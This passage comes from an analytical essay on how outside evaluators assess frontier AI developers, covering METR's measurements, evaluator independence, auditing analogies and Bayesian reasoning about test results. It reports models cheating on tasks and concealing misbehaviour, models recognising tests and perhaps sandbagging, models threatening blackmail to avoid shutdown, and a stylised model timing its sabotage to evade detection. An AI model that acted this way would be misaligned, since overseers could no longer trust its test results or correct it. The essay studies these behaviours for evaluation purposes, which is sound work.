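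The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts. METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the highest figure is far beyond anything METR tested. The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released months earlier.

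None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating attempts as failures suits a customer who wants working software, since a model that cheats on the test gives her nothing she can use. But the model might also have been able to do the task without cheating, and then this rule understates its skill. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although skill at finding loopholes matters to someone who worries about hacking. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data from several of the long tasks that METR would have learned the most from.

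METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers. The problem had been milder with an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon first appeared to be about 13 hours but fell to about 6 after people reviewed its successes and removed those won by cheating.

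### Models that recognise a test

Evidence supports evaluators' worry that models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of the big three developers scored higher than that developer's older ones, and companies have released stronger models since.

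In one part of the study, every model was less likely to judge records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 to be tests, so the choice of records can change the ranking. The study also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it does not show whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

OpenAI's playbook describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which information available to GPT-5.5 suggested that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these trials its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control trials. The model may have no tendency to underperform on purpose, or it may have done well because it recognised the test.

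*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites differing findings on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activity so that it acted as it would with real users. Knecht and colleagues found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. So recognition can invalidate a test, but an evaluator should not assume that it has whenever a model mentions being tested.

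An evaluation overstates a model's safety if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, and understates its capability if the model underperforms on purpose. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly because it has realized that a simulation isn't real, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. Sometimes the evaluator cannot tell which has happened. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

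### From a score to a published conclusion

Evaluators can also read too much into a sound result. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that the researchers had closed off the harmless ways of resisting one by one, though a model could still accept being replaced. The experiment showed what the models could do under that pressure, but many headlines treated it as evidence of what they tend to do. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* also describes a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Some of the criticised researchers replied that extreme scenarios help to identify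 real dangers, and the critics wanted more rigorous tests, not fewer.

Reassuring results are just as easy to misread. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about cases in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and the company had shared it. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer incidents could mean safer models or better concealment, and METR thinks testing before release cannot determine which.

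The developer usually reads the report first. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on private information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the review. If a developer uses such a right to remove bad news, the published result will be biased in the developer's favour.

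In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim, the exact system and safeguards they tested, the budget, the elicitation method and their checks for problems such as cheating and leaked answers when they publish results. These requests are sensible, and a reader who had these details for GPT-5.6 Sol would know not to quote 270 hours as a fact. The playbook also reflects OpenAI's own position. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline for its models in Codex, its own coding product, reasoning that customers are likely to use it. The playbook leaves open how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, and it does not discuss the developer's power to approve reports.

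### What four forms of evaluation can establish

Anyone can run a benchmark on a public product without the developer's permission, and others can repeat it. The result describes a product customers can buy, which makes benchmarks useful for comparing visible capabilities. They reveal little about rare failures and nothing directly about models the developer has not released.

Testing before release can find dangers while there is still time to act on them. It is much better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot, because one working attack is proof, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers needed a better harness. Testers can also work on versions without safeguards, which the public never sees. But they usually use the same kind of interface as a customer, so they cannot see how the company's staff use the model or respond to its mistakes.

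A review of a developer's own risk report examines the company's reasoning. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and much other unpublished material. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Public benchmarks alone could hardly have shown whether they had, because the answer depended on how the company applied its own rule. A review based only on documents is limited, the Forum notes, because documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

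Evaluators who work inside a company can also check what the company does in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

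Both visits were short and narrow, so they offer only indirect evidence of what continuous access would achieve. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, to stay permanently, and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A permanent evaluator could recheck a weakness after the company said it was fixed, and could follow up surprises that a visitor with six days often has no time to pursue.

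When an evaluator gets deeper access, readers may be unable to check what it saw. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a reader who accepts the estimate is relying largely on METR's reputation.

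### How much the auditor takes on trust

The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. The dates and costs are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can detect | What a reader must still assume | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | The company's statements are true and it has no relevant hidden systems | Already possible; $300,000–600,000 |
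| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, logs, incident records and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting, and practices that depart from policy in the areas examined | Other areas are similar and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
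| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has a means of evasion unknown to the system's designers | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit makes it more likely that outsiders learn of an honest mistake, but does little to expose a company that hides things on purpose. An audit doesn't reach a higher level just because the auditor is famous or spends a long time at the company. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews, but it addressed one question and not the company's practices in general.

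### One version, one set of safeguards, one date

A test result describes the system the evaluator tested. The developer can change that system the next day by relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model, without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. At AAL-2 and above, auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and keep watching for changes.

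An audit can also be accurate about a company's main product but mislead readers about the company's internal systems or the versions it offers to selected customers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, even when they examine only part of it.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared on 5 November 2026 and covered the company's models as of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. If each week brought a 5 per cent chance of a change large enough to invalidate a finding, the chance that the finding still held after sixteen weeks would be 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 per cent. The true rate is unknown and differs from one finding to another, but a report can go out of date in the time it takes to write and review it.

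People attach a reputation to a company and carry it over to the company's next model. A company's procedures for approving a release or responding to an incident tend to change more slowly than its models do, so a customer may learn more about the next model from a finding about those procedures than from the last model's score. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining the procedures in depth once or twice a year.

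## Who pays, who gets access and who may publish

An evaluator with good methods can still publish a misleading report if the developer has too much influence over the work. A developer can gain that influence by choosing the evaluator, paying it, limiting what it sees or controlling what it publishes. Nobody has to lie for this to bias the results. Suppose five honest evaluators differ in how strict they are, and a developer knows their past work well enough to pick the most lenient. If strictness follows a normal distribution, the report will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations more favourable than one from an evaluator picked at random.

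### What an evaluator has to lose

Readers who cannot repeat an evaluation have to trust the evaluator, so its own reputation matters in much the same way as a developer's. Let *F* be what an evaluator would lose by offending a developer, such as future fees or early access to models. Let *R* be the value of its good name with everyone else, and *q* the chance that readers find out if it softens a report. Softening the report pays if

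**F > q·R.**

If *F* is 2, *R* is 10 and *q* is 0.1, the evaluator expects to lose 1 by softening its report and 2 by being frank. If *q* rises to 0.3, the expected loss from softening rises to 3, so being frank becomes the better choice. An evaluator that takes no money can still have a large *F* if it needs the developer's permission to do its work.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost a very valuable reputation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. This was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain. But the partner who ran the Enron account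 depended on that one client much more than his colleagues did. Andersen's clients deserted it in 2002, after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

AI evaluators also need developers to trust them with secrets. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. After a serious leak, an evaluator could lose its access to every developer at once, however accurate its reports were.

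An evaluator can also damage its reputation by letting people think it has checked more than it has. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal" procedures. If a developer could claim that METR had audited a model, METR would probably share the blame for any harm the model caused.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The state licensed the auditors, but each factory chose its own and paid it directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the state regulator, that tested whether a different arrangement would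 make the auditors more honest.

Of the 473 factories in the experiment, 233 were chosen at random for a reformed system in which they could no longer pick their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

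Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The reform made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

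The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. Another engineer could also repeat the auditors' measurements within weeks. Evaluators can rerun a programming test in a similar way, but a judgment about whether a model would hide its misbehaviour is much harder to check. The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI better than the size of the effect does.

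### When the issuer pays for its own rating

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, once earned their money from the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies and governments that sell the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

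When Standard & Poor's charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, but the rise was concentrated among bonds that would bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had the most reason to please the issuer.

Issuers still paid for credit ratings in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. Falling house prices and poor forecasting models also contributed, so the figure does not measure the effect of issuer payment alone.

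More competition among raters may not help. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In industries where Fitch had a larger share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher, correlated less with the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted default less well. Klein and Leffler's theory offers an explanation, since competition reduces the future profits from a good reputation and so leaves raters with less to lose. Competition also makes it easier for an issuer to switch to a more generous rater.

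Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later found, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. In *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when Standard & Poor's entered the insurance ratings market, which A.M. Best had dominated, it set a higher standard for a similar rating. Strong insurers had a reason to want the stricter rating because it set them apart. Competition can therefore raise standards if buyers know which raters are strict and reward companies that pass. An AI developer has little reason to choose a strict evaluator if it can advertise the result to people who don't know which evaluators are strict.

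### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Even a certifier that never lies can make more money by withholding information. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed a certifier that learns a product's exact quality and decides in advance how much to reveal. Suppose the values of products to buyers are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unsold products are worth nothing to their sellers.

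If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is 0.5. Sellers with products worth more than 1 pay the fee, and the others sell theirs uncertified for 0.5, the average value of uncertified products. Half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 0.25 per seller.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. If buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless, every seller will pay almost 1 for the certificate. Buyers will pay 1 for a certified product because that is the average value of all products. The certifier earns nearly four times as much as before and tells buyers nothing about quality. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but certifiers in this model cannot lie about quality to win business, whereas a credit-rating agency can.

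Most AI evaluators are nonprofits and do not try to maximize their fees, so the theory does not describe them directly. It still explains why a company's announcement that it has an outside evaluator may mean little. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to work with one, but the one-page accord did not specify how to carry out the reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A developer could keep the promise with a short visit by a friendly consultant or with months of open access, and a buyer would have to read the terms to know which.

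### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October 2026, when it announced that six METR employees had started work with access similar to that of its own staff. Reuters described three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
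| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require some redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic gives METR's staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

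Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR's rights are much stronger than those at the first level, where SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review.

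Access also includes time, without which an evaluator can't make much use of its right to publish. SecureBio agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four, NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

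*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with that aim. The embedded evaluators Anthropic announced in September come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and it pays for their work. The two companies were already commercial partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025).

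Faculty's evaluators therefore work for a company that profits when businesses adopt Claude. NPR noted that neither company's press release about the evaluation work mentioned the possible conflict. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

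Anthropic defended paying Accenture by saying that the work was urgent and that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. It said in its September announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, CNBC (2026) reported. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Accenture has a large reputation to protect among its other clients, but so did Andersen, so separating evaluation from other business would be more reassuring than either company's good intentions.

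### What METR accepts and what it refuses

METR depends much less on developers' money. It takes no payment for assessing the risks of AI systems, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR received in all of 2024. Some of the promised money may arrive over several years, but METR can now afford to turn down a developer's fees.

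METR still needs the developers' cooperation. It has disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, NPR reported. Of the 22 entries in its list of risk assessments up to September 2026, METR marked 19 as partnerships with companies. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download, so METR could test them without asking. It cannot look inside OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company allows it.

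On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee may not want to describe a safety problem in front of a manager. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes another of METR's October proposals, that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

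### The argument over publication

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September not to control evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of those people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

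Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say if it had made major redactions. However, Reuters had seen a type of contract already in use that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

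An embedded evaluator could take a company's secret training methods to a competitor, deliberately or by accident. Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having company employees watch embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks. But an observer might discourage staff from speaking freely, and evaluators who could never work at a second developer would have less basis for comparing companies' practices.

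The evaluators' report on the Hugging Face break-in shows that a developer can influence a report without forbidding any conclusion. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else they considered important. They acknowledged that they wrote and redacted the report partly with the worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Frank reporting could therefore reduce access for all evaluators, a risk that no contract mentions.

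Openness about redactions helps readers judge a report they can't check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. In its later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can reasonably put more weight on the evidence in the first report, but without these statements they couldn't have known that the two differed.

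### OpenAI's dismissals and its four assessors

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations. There is not enough public evidence to decide between the two accounts.

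The two accounts could also both be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in an AI newsletter, that all three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals. However, OpenAI was still letting outsiders publish unwelcome results. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

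OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November. Besides METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, it chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each assessment. The terms vary a good deal:

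| Assessor | Subject | Time | Publication and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Not stated | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
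| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers may never learn of a problem that employees describe only in conversation.

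OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give assessors the kind of access an employee has. The November terms fall well short of this promise. Zvi notes that the assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, makes similar criticisms and adds that OpenAI often gets to approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

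OpenAI says it expects these relationships to deepen. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of NPR's reporting, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the industry had no established standards for embedded evaluations. By the same account, assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, but OpenAI's management has to know about the conversation. That is better than a ban, but it does not give a worried employee the privacy METR had asked for.

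### Changing who chooses and who pays

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a leading company, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time, about as much as large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to another developer after a set period so that neither side became too comfortable with the other.

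If developers paid evaluators through a shared fund, no single developer could cut off an evaluator's income after a bad report. But if contributions were voluntary, developers could still threaten to leave the fund together, so a compulsory levy would protect evaluators better. A fund also can't help an evaluator that a developer denies access. METR already has enough money to work without developers' fees, but its weakness is that it still depends on them for access.

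Random assignment would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as it did in Gujarat. It would work best for routine tests that many firms can do. Only a few organisations may be qualified to test for biological risks or try to detect a scheming model, and choosing randomly among three of them would change little if all three depend on the same developers. Even then, a second evaluator could copy the repeat measurements from Gujarat by rerunning a random fifth of the first one's tests, which would raise the chance of exposing a lenient report without doubling the cost.

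Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute do not need developers' fees, but they can have other reasons to go easy on companies. Their government may want to attract investment or keep ahead of another country, and their staff may hope for better-paid jobs at the companies they test. Freedman and Hadfield are campaigning for another option, private evaluators licensed by government. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on large developers and start "rubber-stamping" their work. Gujarat's auditors already had licences when they were reporting false readings, so oversight has to include how evaluators are chosen and paid.

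Public statements about redactions and access would be the easiest remedy to adopt, because they require no new institution and reveal no trade secrets. A developer could still withhold information, but it would be harder to conceal that it had done so. The most useful statements would also list the requests that the developer refused, since a report can have no redactions because the evaluator never saw anything sensitive.

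### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Both METR's evaluators and bank examiners work alongside staff, see internal documents and can stay to find out whether the company fixes a problem. But a regulator chooses a bank's examiners, and the bank can't send them away. American examiners can demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to do anything.

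Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas six people at a frontier developer would struggle to read the internal documents while also designing tests. He regards METR's work as a pilot and would treat its findings accordingly. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it could not send teams as large as those of bank examiners to several developers, even if all of them agreed.

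METR can publish its findings, whereas American law generally keeps bank examiners' reports on individual banks confidential. METR's main power is to inform people outside the company, who may then put pressure on it, while an examiner's is to make the bank act.

Bank examiners have an uneven record even though they have legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

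Some examiners are also consistently more lenient than others. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn on a fixed timetable. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the timetable determined who came next regardless of the bank's condition, the researchers could attribute the difference to the examiners. Readers could make a similar comparison if a second evaluator took turns with METR at Anthropic, but so far only METR has that level of access.

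## How a test result should change trust in a developer

Most people who read an evaluation already have an opinion of the developer. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to combine that opinion with the new evidence. Readers use the developer's reputation to estimate, for example, how likely its system is to meet a safety standard, then raise or lower that estimate based on the test result.

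The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. In this form,

**odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.**

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a good system would get a given result divided by the chance that a bad one would. If good and bad systems pass equally often, the ratio for a pass is 1, and a pass should not change anyone's mind.

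### A well-regarded developer and an unknown one

Suppose a reader gives a well-regarded developer a 0.80 chance of meeting the standard and an unknown one a 0.40 chance. A system that meets the standard passes either test 95 per cent of the time. A system that falls short passes a weak test 50 per cent of the time and a strong test 10 per cent of the time. A pass on the weak test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, which raises the well-regarded developer's odds of 4 to 1 to 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

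| Result | Likelihood ratio | Well-regarded developer | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Passes the weak test | 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Passes the strong test | 9.5 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Fails the weak test | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Fails the strong test | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The gap in probability between the two developers shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32 after both pass the weak test, but to 0.11 after both pass the strong one. In each case, the well-regarded developer's odds remain six times the other's. Its reputation raises its odds somewhat less than one strong pass, which multiplies them by 9.5, and about as much as three weak passes.

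Failing even the weak test is damaging, because good systems seldom fail it. A pass and a failure therefore don't cancel out. If the well-regarded developer passes one strong test and fails a second, independent one, its probability drops to 0.68, below where it started.

Ideally, the starting probability would be based on the share of similar developers' systems that had met the standard. Nobody has that data for frontier AI, so a figure like 0.80 is a judgment. The probability should be higher for a developer that would lose more from being caught cutting quality than it would save by doing so.

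Readers with different starting points will react differently to the same report, and a large change of mind doesn't necessarily mean that a reader made a mistake earlier. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves one reader from 0.30 to 0.63 and another from 0.90 to 0.97, and both may have started from a reasonable reading of what they knew. After METR estimated that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed, Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that he had changed his views only slightly because he had expected as much. He added that anyone who changed their mind a lot must have made a mistake earlier. That criticism is fair only if the evidence already available to those readers justified a higher starting probability.

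### What makes a test strong

The number of tests matters less than whether a bad system would behave differently from a good one while taking them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a company that gives its coding assistant a 50 per cent chance of being inclined to write insecure code, then runs 1,000 tests. If a flawed assistant writes insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the circumstances, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every test. A clean record then reduces the odds of a flaw to less than 1 in 20,000.

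But a flawed assistant that can tell tests from real use could behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and after 1,000 clean tests the company should still put the odds of a flaw at 50:50.

The paper also considers an assistant that cannot tell tests from real use but chooses a rate of sabotage that lets it do as much as it can without getting caught. If it gains nothing from tasks it does properly, its best rate is about one in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it introduces about ten vulnerabilities over 10,000 real uses. A clean record would reduce the probability of a flaw from 50 to 27 per cent, a much weaker result than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call the example highly stylised, and it assumes a very calculating model. More practically, they point out that extra tests may add nothing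 if real use contains clues that tests lack, because a model can behave well until it sees one. Making the tests more realistic would then help more than running more of them.

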